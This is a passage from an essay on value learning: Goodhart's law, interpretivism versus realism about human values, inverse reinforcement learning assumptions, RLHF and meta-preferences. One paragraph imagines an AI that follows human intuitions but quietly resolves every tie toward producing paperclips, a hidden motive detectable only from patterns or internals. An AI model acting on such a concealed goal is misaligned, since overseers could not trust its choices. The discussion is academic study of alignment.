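- *Extremal*: scores go with knowledge among ordinary children, but perhaps not among those who do nothing except practice tests.
- *Causal*: giving children the answers raises their scores without teaching them the subject.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different aim, such as a head teacher who wants a bonus, learns to exploit the test.

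If people have true values V, and an AI maximizes an approximation U, the same reasoning suggests that it will find situations in which U is high and V is low. The better the AI is at maximizing, the more likely this becomes. Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart. It makes teaching human values to an AI look hopeless, because any account of them that the AI learns will be slightly wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025) similarly argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can perfectly translate a developer's intent into a formal objective, so every objective will misstate it to some degree. Their argument assumes that such an intent exists.

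Steiner denies that people have any such V, writing that we don't have our "values written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls". To extract values from a person, someone has to decide where she ends and her environment begins, what to do if she says different things at different times, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never met. Different decisions give different values, and Steiner thinks no set of decisions is uniquely right.

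He therefore proposes Relative Goodhart, which replaces the usual version's comparison between a proxy and a person's true values. It compares one model of her values with other reasonable models, especially the ones that seem obvious to us when we talk about her. If an AI makes the world extremely good according to one model, the result will often be bad according to the others. In the extremal mechanism, for example, the situations that score highest on one model tend to be unusual, and the models score unusual situations differently.

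In easy cases the two versions agree. Steiner describes trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they brought from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers clearly didn't get what they wanted, because a model on which they wanted a clean pool predicts their behavior far better than one on which they wanted a pool full of scraps. Steiner calls a preference "competent" to the extent that crediting someone with it helps predict her behavior simply and in many contexts. When nearly all the competent models agree about what a person wants, we can talk as if she had one true value.

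Predictive success can't be the whole standard because, as with Ruth's reading C, it wouldn't on its own rule out a model of the trainers as people who love scraps and are bad at getting them. Steiner partly avoids the problem by considering only models that treat people as agents with recognizably human limitations. But he calls the definition of this set "somewhat magical", meaning that a definition should be possible but he doesn't know how to give it. His version of Goodhart's law therefore needs normative assumptions too.

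Cases are harder when one person's competent preferences conflict. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar. The first preference relies on a model in which his day consists of activities such as dancing, playing computer games or taking the bus, and the second on a model in which it consists of brief sensations. An AI can't work out from either model how much dancing a spoonful of sugar is worth. Keeping him at home eating sugar forever would clearly be wrong, but there are many compromises between that and a sensible life, and no obvious way to rank them.

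An AI could abuse this freedom. Steiner imagines one that follows human moral intuitions wherever they are clear, but settles every apparent tie in favor of whichever option produces more paperclips. Any single decision might be hard to fault, since each would be acceptable on some reasonable model of what people want. Christiano's definition handles this case better than one based on results, because the AI's motive is wrong even if every decision is acceptable in this sense. We could detect the motive only from the pattern of many decisions or by examining the system's internals.

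### One model that loves the meal

If several models of a person are acceptable, an AI has to combine their verdicts somehow. Steiner gives the example of choosing a meal using ten models of your taste in food. Nine of them rate some peculiar dish 2 out of 10, and one rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose the alternative is an ordinary dinner that every model rates 8. Which meal the AI should choose depends on how it combines the scores:

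| Way of combining the ten scores | Peculiar dish | Ordinary dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 8 |
| Median | 2 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 8 |

The mean is (9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8, so an AI that averages the models will serve the peculiar dish. Steiner thinks it shouldn't. He would give more weight to the pessimistic models or count disagreement between the models against a meal. The last two rows show simple versions of these approaches.

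Averaging would make sense if exactly one model were true and each had a one in ten chance of being it. The dish would then offer a nine in ten chance of a poor dinner and a one in ten chance of the best dinner anyone has ever eaten. But if all ten models are acceptable descriptions of the same person, the dish still scores 2 under nine of them and 1,000 under the other after the person has eaten it, and no further discovery about the person could show that 1,000 was the right score.

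A believer in true values can also refuse the dish, on the grounds that a model that gives 1,000 on a ten-point scale has obviously malfunctioned. But she has to be very sure of this. If she gives the odd model a probability of *p* and averages the models' scores, she will choose the dish whenever *p* is more than about 0.6 percent, because 1,000*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is then more than 8. An AI that searches millions of possible meals will probably find one that gets a wildly inflated score from some model with a probability of 1 percent.

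The case is less decisive about averaging itself. The peculiar dish has such a high mean only because we put all ten models on the same scale, and the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Dividing every score in the odd model by 1,000 doesn't change the tastes it represents, but the peculiar dish then averages 1.9 and the ordinary dinner about 7.2. Averaging the models therefore requires a reason for choosing one set of units over another, and Steiner regards comparing preferences across models as an open problem. Someone who solved it might have good grounds for averaging as a fair compromise between the models, even without assuming that one of them is true.

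The median has a different drawback. It ignores how low a minority of the models rate a dish. If six models rated a dish 8 and four rated it −1,000, the median would still be 8. A rule that gives extra weight to the lowest ratings would reject that dish too. But such a rule may reject nearly everything once there are enough models, because almost any meal will get a terrible rating from at least one of them.

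More generally, Steiner recommends keeping the world within what he calls the domain of validity of our preferences, the range of situations where the models of us broadly agree. He compares this to using Newton's mechanics only for things that move much more slowly than light. Outside that range, he says in *Goodhart: Endgame*, it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to people at all, and we shouldn't expect to find an indescribable paradise that only one model can appreciate.

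A commenter on that post pointed out that sometimes every option is outside the familiar range, because the future differs from the past and people will want advanced AI to invent new technologies. Steiner agrees that staying within the range could be a drawback for anyone who hopes to "make renovations to the galaxy". Steiner's advice could also have ruled out anesthetics and elections by secret ballot in 1500. Most people then had no settled opinion about either, so models of their preferences might well have disagreed, and the advice is to avoid whatever the models disagree about. It seems best suited to irreversible changes.

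### Objections to the relative version

One reader of the sequence objected that Steiner argues for the wrong conclusion. The reader considered it uncontroversial and not very interesting that no agent with fixed beliefs and desires matches a human being *exactly*. It would be interesting if no such agent came close enough to be a good model, the reader said, but Steiner gives reasons why a good model is hard to infer, and one could still exist. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against people's habit of imagining that they can tell how well an AI is doing by checking the results against someone's actual utility. The reader answered that Steiner seemed to be calling this approach wrong while arguing only that it was too difficult to use. Steiner accepted that he needed to be clearer about what he was claiming.

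Steiner hasn't shown that true values don't exist. He lists decisions that an observer has to make when inferring a person's values, but unless those decisions would still be open to someone who knew everything about the person, he is again arguing from a lack of evidence to the lack of a fact. In the last post, he says what follows if different inferences remain possible even given the exact state of his brain, but he doesn't show that they do.

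Much of Steiner's approach still survives the objection. A realist who thinks that Ruth has true values but can't look them up can also only compare models of her. The realist therefore has the same reason as Steiner to distrust a plan that only one model favors. They differ when the models still disagree after the realist has learned all she can. The realist will treat the remaining disagreement as uncertainty and assign probabilities, and Steiner won't.

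The same reader thought the danger might be greater if there are no true values. On this view, the existence of true values is a generous assumption in arguments from Goodhart's law, which show that optimizing a proxy is dangerous even in the best case, where there is a right answer for the proxy to approximate. If there is no right answer, the difficulty remains and could get worse, or at least be different. Steiner is more hopeful. He thinks Absolute Goodhart makes the target too small, and that an AI only has to land somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values we could reasonably attribute to someone, not on the single point of her true values.

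They can both be right, because they describe different targets. Of the four assistants, the one that always saves is perfect on reading A, and the one that copies Ruth is perfect on reading B. An assistant that only has to be perfect on *some* admissible reading therefore has two ways to succeed, one more than if A were simply true. But none of the four is perfect on *every* admissible reading. So indeterminacy makes alignment easier if an AI only has to serve someone under one reasonable interpretation, and harder if it has to serve them under all of them. The stricter demand is more attractive for choices that nobody can reverse.

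Another reader suggested that Steiner doesn't need to talk about disagreeing models of a person, because one person can have many preferences that sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. For example, the reader dislikes killing people and likes saving lives. These preferences conflict in the trolley problem, where killing one person would save several others.

Steiner accepted the rephrasing but not the picture that usually goes with it, of the mind as a committee of smaller agents who bargain with each other. His wish to save people and his wish not to kill don't, for instance, agree to pull the trolley's lever one way this week and the other way next week. He thinks a person has something like ten thousand overlapping models, most of them not at all like agents, rather than a couple of dozen distinct characters.

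The reader's suggestion matters to the argument about alignment because a realist can accept it. Joan's conflicting desires could all be real states of her mind and still leave open what she wants overall, so premise 1 could be true even if interpretivism is false. A realist who accepted premises 2 and 3 would face the same problem as Steiner and could answer it in the same way, by pointing out that some plans satisfy one of Joan's desires without frustrating any other.

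On either description, someone or something has to resolve the conflicts that remain. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about aligning AI with people whose parts want different things, warns against leaving this to a learning process that nobody understands. Some parts' values may be harder for the system to compute, or the process may amplify some values over others. The result could then depend much more on the process than on what the person originally wanted. If salaries are easier for Joan's assistant to compare than friendships, it may recommend Lisbon for that reason alone.

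### Joan's fourth offer

When the letter from Lisbon arrives, the friends' readings of Joan agree about several things her assistant could do. Deleting the letter would fail her on both readings, because even the friend who thinks she wants to stay says she enjoys having an offer. Asking the hospital for another month would probably help her on both. If she wants to go but loses her nerve, she has more time to find it, and if she likes having the option, she keeps it for longer. The assistant can therefore see that asking for more time is better than deleting the letter without knowing what Joan wants overall.

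If the readings tie, however, there is no single outcome the assistant should aim for, and no fact about whether an assistant that presses Joan to accept is better aligned with her than one that drafts a gracious refusal. Anyone scoring the two assistants for alignment would have to favor one friend's reading over the other's or choose a way to combine them. This is a serious loss, because the move is the decision Joan most needs help with, and she has to answer the hospital when the extra month ends.

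## Assumptions that select one reading of a person

People who build software to learn what users want also have to choose between readings, usually before they collect any data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function fits a person's conduct when paired with a suitable planner. A program that reports a single reward function must therefore assume something about the planner. Researchers have tried many such assumptions, which lead to different conclusions about Ruth.

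### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is that people tend to do what is best by their own values but make random slips, which are rarer the more they cost. This is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(s, a) is the total value she can expect if she takes a and acts well from then on, and β measures how rational she is. If β is zero, she chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action.

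Suppose that Ruth is a little less regular than before. Over 20 evenings, she was rested on ten and saved on nine of those, and she was tired on ten and spent on nine of those. With only two actions, the formula becomes

ln(P(save) / P(spend)) = β · (R(save) − R(spend))

If β is 1 and she saves nine times out of ten, saving must score ln 9, or about 2.2, more than spending. But the answer depends on which evenings count and on whether her wants can change when she is tired:

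| Assumption | How much more saving scores than spending | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One want, and β is 1 every evening | 0 | She doesn't care either way |
| Wants can change with tiredness, and β is 1 every evening | 2.2 rested, −2.2 tired | She wants what she does (reading B) |
| One want, and β is 0 when she is tired | 2.2 | She wants to save (reading A) |
| One want, and β is 0 when she is rested | −2.2 | She wants not to save (reading C) |

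The first two rows use ordinary noisy rationality, and neither yields reading A. If her slips were random, they wouldn't nearly all fall on tired evenings, so the method must either count the pattern as part of what she wants or average over all the evenings and lose it. Averaging also makes the wants it assigns her depend on her workload. If she were tired on 14 evenings out of 20 and otherwise behaved the same way, the first assumption would imply that she wants to spend.

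The third row follows *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which recommends lowering β wherever a cognitive bias is likely to distort someone's judgment. This gives the answer Ruth's friends would expect, but the fourth row uses the same technique. Someone who thought Ruth was anxious about money when rested, and relaxed enough to please herself only when tired, would lower β on the rested evenings. We can't tell from her record of saving and spending which evenings to discount.

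Even the sign of β is a normative assumption, because flipping the signs of both β and the reward function leaves the behavior unchanged. By making β positive, we assume that people do what they want more often than what they don't want.

### Models with named biases

The assumption of noisy rationality works poorly for people who make the same mistake every day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes daily but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what they value. The paper therefore builds two particular departures from rationality into the planner: false beliefs and a tendency to give in to nearby temptations.

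The model represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose Ruth gets 6 points immediately from spending, or 10 points a day later from saving. If k is 1, saving is worth 10/2 = 5 tonight, so she spends. But when she thinks about tomorrow evening, both outcomes are a day further away. Spending is then worth 6/2 = 3 and saving 10/3, about 3.3, so she plans to save. If k falls to 0.5 when she is rested, saving is worth about 6.7 tonight, so she saves. Her two undiscounted values, 6 and 10, never change, so the model yields reading A.

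Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from sophisticated ones, who do. In one of their examples, a naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and ends up eating there. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If Ruth set up an automatic transfer every morning, she would be sophisticated in this sense.

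The model can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. After seeing an agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once, it gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe. To check this, Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them agreed, which is almost an even split. The model has better support from another experiment, in which 120 people who had already seen the agent favor the cafe rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for its choosing the donut.

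In these experiments, success means agreeing with ordinary human judges. Interpretivists can hold that the assumptions people share are part of what "want" means, which would make this close to the right test. For a realist, the judges' opinions are only evidence of what a person wants, and the judges could all be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgment as a priority for further work.

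The model also assumes that Ruth's undiscounted values are her real ones. Her choices are equally consistent with her caring more about the present when she is tired, in which case her discounting isn't a mistake. Treating k as a taste instead of a bias would move it from the planner to the reward function.

### Learning the planner from examples

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

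Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. To get past the theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This doesn't exclude someone who always does the opposite of what she wants, so they needed a further assumption and tried two. One was that the person is close to optimal. The other was that we already know what she wants in some tasks, so we can learn her planner from those and use it to interpret her behavior in the rest.

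They tested both versions on 12 simulated agents moving around a grid. The agents included an optimal one, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted one, and ones that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, each with a noisy twin. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers measured how much of the greatest possible reward a program would earn by pursuing the inferred goals:

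| What the method assumes | Share of possible reward, averaged over the agents |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86% |
| We know its reward in some tasks | 90% |

Learning the planner therefore helped, but a neural network plans imprecisely. For an optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered goals worth 98 percent of the possible reward, while the network's were worth about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for now, programs would need to compromise between assuming known biases and learning them.

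Their most revealing result came from removing the assumption that the agent is close to optimal. The network then learned planner and reward together from a random start, and acting on the goals it inferred earned only 2.6 percent of the possible reward. Yet this version predicted the agents' behavior best. It correctly predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's moves in new grids, while no other version exceeded 64 percent. The exact algorithm, which had recovered that agent's goals almost perfectly, predicted only 26 percent. These prediction figures are all low partly because several moves are often equally good. Acting on the inferred goals earned the same 2.6 percent whichever agent the network was trained on, which suggests that it had encoded the behavior entirely in the planner without using the reward, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent reading.

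### How errors in the planner spread to the reward

All these methods use a planner that is at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors are harmless. A program that assumes perfect rationality can go wrong if the person departs from it at all. A program that assumes noisy rationality tolerates more errors. If it is wrong only about β, it still ranks all policies correctly. It also identifies the best policy as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. On reading A, Ruth doesn't meet this condition, because on tired evenings she usually does what is worse for her.

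The 2022 results covered only whether the inferred reward function was exactly right in the relevant respect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a slightly wrong discount rate is not guaranteed to lead to a similar reward function, although the 2022 paper had presumed it would. The 2024 paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. If the program is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the effects of the person's actions, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two functions are nearly unrelated.

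A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose that Ruth values each day at γ times the day before. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to her score whenever she moves from state s to state s′. When we add up her discounted scores, all the Φ terms cancel except the one for the state she started in, so the addition never affects what she should do. Her behavior therefore can't reveal whether her reward function contains such terms. But a program that assumes a different rate, γ′, will treat γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the harmless addition, and

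γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless for Ruth, but the rest is a bonus for reaching s′. If γ is 0.98, γ′ is 0.99 and Φ(s′) is 10,000, the bonus is 100 points, which could easily outweigh everything she really cares about.

This is a worst case, and a program limited to simple reward functions might never produce one with such huge hidden terms. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidates could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward function is still among them. Another of their theorems, about small errors in the observed behavior, depends on how they measure the distance between reward functions. Someone who saves 50.1 percent of the time and someone who saves 49.9 percent of the time behave almost identically, but by their measure the two have opposite goals. If Ruth hardly cares about saving, confusing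 the two does little harm. But she might care a great deal and be very bad at acting on it. We couldn't tell which is true, because behavior shows only the product of β and the difference in value.

Skalse and Abate assume that a true reward function exists. An interpretivist can still use their results, because a discount rate is part of a standard of interpretation. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. If two nearby rates were equally defensible but gave Ruth very different goals, her wants would be less determinate than they seem.

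Some later methods try to reduce the error by collecting more informative behavior. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows a person's rationality, β, to differ from one feature of a task to another. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might think about keeping it upright and forget about the laptop underneath. The robot asks the person to give another demonstration with the neglected feature in mind, and the method then gives that feature a high β and the others a low one. The method assumes that people reveal what they want when they pay attention to it.

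In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study interactions in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, as when a ranger chooses a patrol and a poacher reacts. They prove that if the leader keeps to one strategy, she can end up with a poor plan however long she watches the follower respond. If she varies her strategy, the loss from her ignorance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve much on that rate. But the proof assumes that the follower is noisily rational and that the leader knows which features of the situation he cares about. Without these assumptions, she would again have to choose among readings of him that fit every response.

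### Choosing for every reward that fits

Most methods pick one reward function that fits the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. If we assume a person acts optimally, we rule out every reward function by which she could have done better. If we assume only that she falls short of the optimum by at most t points, we rule out fewer. If she says one course of events is no better than another, we rule out every function that scores the first higher. The remaining functions form the *feasible set*.

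The program then chooses the option x with the smallest possible loss in the worst case:

minimize over x: the maximum, over every r in the feasible set, of Loss(r, x)

In a simulated example, a program has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left on a three-lane road. She gives a ball on the road a value of 0.7, a square 0.1 and a triangle 0.2, and the true strength of her preference is 0.39. The program doesn't know these numbers and has only six pieces of feedback, which are compatible with any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A program that picked any reward function compatible with the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. But the range includes both negative and positive values, so even the robust program can't be sure which way Alice prefers to steer.

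Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, compares two policies in this way. With high probability, its error is at most a chosen margin above the smallest achievable worst-case error. The data and computing time it needs grow only moderately as the problem gets larger or the margin smaller. The guarantee requires at least one reward function that satisfies all the feedback with room to spare. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, only reward functions that score all three equally fit the feedback, so the guarantee no longer applies.

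Robustness doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption. Suppose Ruth's original, perfectly regular habits lose her at most one point over a rested and a tired evening. Readings A and C both fit this assumption but give her opposite wants, so no assistant can guarantee a smaller loss than one that copies her. If we assume instead that she loses nothing, we rule out both A and C, and only readings like B remain. We need an assumption other than a limit on her irrationality to keep A and exclude C.

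Suppose that further feedback leaves only A and B. The robust assistant will save when she is rested and toss a coin when she is tired, and its expected loss is half a point on either reading. Williams's theory of indeterminacy counts against this coin-tossing. If we look for a robust *reward function* rather than a policy, we may get the midpoint of A and B, which values saving on rested evenings and is indifferent on tired ones. Neither A nor B describes her that way. Lazzati and Metelli note that the robust choice can lie outside the feasible set, which they find counterintuitive.

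They present their method as a way to protect against ignorance of a true reward function. But the bound holds for every function in the feasible set, whether or not one of them is true. An interpretivist who thought A and B tied could therefore use the same calculation to limit how badly an assistant does on any admissible reading, though she would still have to justify measuring both readings in the same units. She would define success as applying the standard well, since she thinks there is no single answer to find.

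### Watching someone who is still learning

A person can also choose poorly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of movies before discovering that she prefers thrillers. A program that assumed she was already acting optimally would misread her early choices. The paper analyzes what an observer can work out under two different assumptions about how she learns.

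The first is that she is a *no-regret* learner. This means that her total loss over T rounds, compared with having chosen the best option every time, is at most some f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks toward zero. She can learn in any way that achieves this. The observer can then simply predict that she likes whatever she chose last time. In their setting, the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T), because the observer's predictions match her choices one round late.

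But the observer may not learn anything beyond her favorite. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She might love thrillers and hate everything else, or like all movies equally. She has no regret in either case, and her behavior is the same, so any method of inferring her preferences from it must be badly wrong in one of them.

The second assumption is that she is noisily rational about her current estimates of what she likes, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often she chooses each option. If p(a) is the share of rounds in which she chose a, the estimate is

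R(a) = (1/β) · (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options)

For example, if she watches thrillers 70 percent of the time, comedies 20 percent and westerns 10 percent, and β is 1, the scores are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Adding the same number to all three scores would leave the percentages unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once she has tried every option at least once, the observer's average error shrinks as she learns, provided no option becomes vanishingly rare. They also conjecture how fast the observer can learn to match her choice probabilities, but this remains an open problem.

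So the observer learns more from someone who keeps making mistakes than from someone who stops, but only if the person making mistakes makes worse ones less often, in exactly the proportions given by the formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't capture the limits of human rationality, since a person would need to know the exact value of every option to err in this way.

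Both models assume that people correct their mistakes with experience. If for ten years Ruth has spent money on evenings when she is tired, a no-regret model implies that she wants to spend it then. Under Evans and colleagues' model, a person can give in to the same temptation forever and still want something else. The new paper's guarantees are proved only for learners who meet its conditions, so we can't use them to tell whether Ruth's habit reflects something she has learned about herself or a failure to learn.

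### What training on human ratings assumes

Developers of language models make a version of the same assumption on a large scale. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and developers then train the language model to score well. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as

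P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. This formula is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

If 75 percent of raters prefer the first answer, its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula gives the same result whether all raters have the same mild preference and each picks the first answer three times out of four, or three quarters of them always want the first answer, for instance because it is shorter, and one quarter always want the second. In the second case, the method treats the minority's preference as if it were occasional mistakes by people who prefer the first answer.

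More comparisons may not help. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly on every pair if half ranked the answers B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. If each rater judges only one pair, these two populations produce identical data, although everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports more generally that pairwise choices alone don't identify the different types of raters, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers. It adds that some people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

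Raters' uneven attention causes a further problem. A rater who skims may prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in the fourth paragraph to a clumsy but correct one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when attention is uneven, the scores that Bradley–Terry estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data. It measures error against a "deliberative reward", roughly the evaluation a person intends once everything relevant is in view. Choosing that target is sensible, but it is also a normative assumption, since it gives a rater's considered verdict authority over the one she actually gave.

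Other methods estimate how far to trust each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater a number and multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by it. If the number is negative, the method treats that rater's choices as reversed, which makes sense for someone who deliberately picks the worse answer every time. But here too, reversing the sign of every score and every rater's number would leave the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell which raters to reverse without assuming something like most raters being honest.

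Developers could reply that they never meant to discover anyone's values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't claim that human values are literally a single number, and describes the reward model as a proxy, not a measuring device. On this view, the reward model succeeds if it ranks new answers as the raters would. Developers can test this, but a model that had learned to reproduce the raters' careless judgments would pass.

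### Whether an experiment could tell

Suppose two teams build assistants for Ruth from the same records. One team assumes that her choices on tired evenings are lapses, and the other assumes that she wants different things when she is tired. Comparing their predictions may not show which team is right. The first team can set β to −1 on tired evenings, which means assuming that she usually does the opposite of what she wants, and its predictions will then be identical to the second team's. Shah and colleagues also found that a method can be the best at predicting an agent and almost the worst at finding its goals.

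Simulations do have a right answer, because the researchers wrote the reward function themselves. A simulation can show that a method works *if* its assumptions are true, but Shah and colleagues say that using only simulated agents was a core limitation of their study. Nobody wrote a reward function for Ruth, so the teams have no known answer to check against. They could ask her which assistant she prefers after a month with each, but she may praise the strict one in the morning and curse it at night, and the teams would disagree about which answer to count.

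A better experiment would use Shah and colleagues' idea of starting from tasks where we already know what someone wants. The teams could ask Ruth to play a simple game for cash prizes, once when she is rested and once when she is tired. Both teams agree that she wants to win. If she plays much worse when tired, and makes the same sort of shortsighted choices she makes with her savings, this supports the first team. If she plays just as well, it is harder to blame her spending on poor planning when tired. The test assumes that she plans games and budgets in a similar way, which may be false, but the result could still change a reasonable person's mind.

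The experiment would not show whether the winning team had discovered a fact about Ruth or applied a good standard to her. A realist and an interpretivist would run the same experiment and build the same assistant. But the realist would take her performance in the game as evidence of a desire she already had, while the interpretivist would say that her performance helps make one reading of her the best.

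## Who sets the standard, and whether the person may be changed to fit it

If an interpretation of Ruth is correct only by some standard, whoever chooses the standard helps determine what she wants. When methods learn people's wants from data, researchers and engineers choose the standard. Ruth might reasonably ask to choose it herself. She has another reason to worry about who is in charge, because an assistant that fails to match what she wants could change what she wants instead.

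### Letting people say how to interpret them

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, including about how other people or machines should interpret them. Ruth may wish she cared less about clothes, or want her assistant to ignore what she says when she is tired. Steiner thinks AI systems should rely on such wishes. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he writes that choosing a model of people "should look like learning about how humans want to be modeled". People's meta-preferences would determine which of their preferences count and how to resolve conflicts between those preferences. This fits his relative version of Goodhart's law, in which an AI can interpret Ruth in a way she would reject even if she has no true values for it to get wrong.

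Armstrong has described a procedure for doing this in a research agenda on synthesizing a person's preferences. He prefers "synthesizing" to "learning" because he thinks the result is partly constructed. The procedure, which Steiner summarizes in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, sorts a person's simple preferences by level, with preferences about other preferences higher up. It then combines them from the top down into a single utility function, revising its own method after each level.

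Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons someone makes in her head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Each has a weight for its strength, and meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. Suppose that on tired evenings Ruth's wish to spend has a weight of 3 and her wish to save a weight of 2, so spending wins. A strong desire to be someone who saves might double the weight of saving to 4, and saving would win. A vague wish to be more careful might raise it only to 2.4, which is not enough. Armstrong intends this result, because he thinks a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically overrule a strong ordinary preference.

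An AI could discover many of these preferences only by asking, and Armstrong acknowledges that a question can create a preference where none existed. He would therefore use only short questions that leave the person much as she was. But the experiments on prices and bets suggest that even a short question can affect the answer, so Ruth's opinion of her tired self may depend on who asks her and how. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that their views of their own rationality can change with their experiences. They conclude that we can't simply adopt a person's own view of which of her choices are mistakes.

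### Interpreting a wish about interpretation

An assistant has to find out what Ruth's meta-preferences are before it can follow them, and they are as open to interpretation as her other preferences. By one standard, "Ignore what I do when I'm tired" expresses a settled wish, but by another it is something she says in the mornings to appear virtuous. The meta-preferences were supposed to supply the standard, but the assistant needs a standard to identify them.

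Whether this circle does any harm depends on the person. Suppose Ruth says, both when she is rested and when she is tired, that the assistant should listen to her when she is rested. The assistant will then end up trusting what she says when rested, even if it starts by trusting what she says when tired.

But suppose she trusts whichever mood she is in. When rested, she says that her tired self has no judgment, and when tired, she says that her rested self is a prig. An assistant that trusts the rested Ruth will find that she approves, and so will one that trusts the tired Ruth. Both standards pass their own test, so which one the assistant uses depends on where it starts. If she *distrusted* whichever mood she was in, neither standard would pass, and an assistant that followed her latest instructions about whom to trust would switch back and forth forever.

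Steiner admits that his proposal is self-referential and says "I think that's acceptable". In his view, people can want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without any deep justification. A learning process also needs a starting point. Its designers must even choose whether it learns the values of human beings or those of the evolutionary process that produced them. People's opinions about how the AI interprets them could then correct the starting point.

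If people have no true values to check against, this is a good answer to anyone who demands a standard with no human input. But it leaves the designers with more authority than "model people as they want to be modeled" suggests, because their choice of starting point determines the result for someone who trusts whichever mood she is in. Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how simple the starting point can be and how to turn what people say about interpretation into changes in the procedure.

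Armstrong avoids part of the circle by allowing a meta-preference to refer only to preferences on lower levels. This excludes some awkward cases in which a preference would apply to itself. For example, the wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so following it would strengthen it, while the wish for complex values is also simple, so following it would weaken it. But somebody still has to choose the rule for combining preferences at the top level, and Armstrong applies his default rule there even to people who would object to it. He hopes that such choices won't matter much as long as the result avoids disasters. That is plausible for disasters, since nearly all of a person's preferences oppose them, but less plausible for Joan's move to Lisbon, where a small change in the weights could reverse the answer.

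What someone wants also differs from how she would like people to see her. Wanting his friends to think him generous does not make a man generous. Both realists and interpretivists can treat such a wish as one piece of evidence among many. Meta-preferences are more convincing as permissions. If Ruth tells her bank to refuse any payment after nine in the evening, the bank may do so even if it does not know what she most deeply wants. But if she calls at ten to withdraw that permission, it is unclear whether the bank still has it.

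### Standards that companies and communities write

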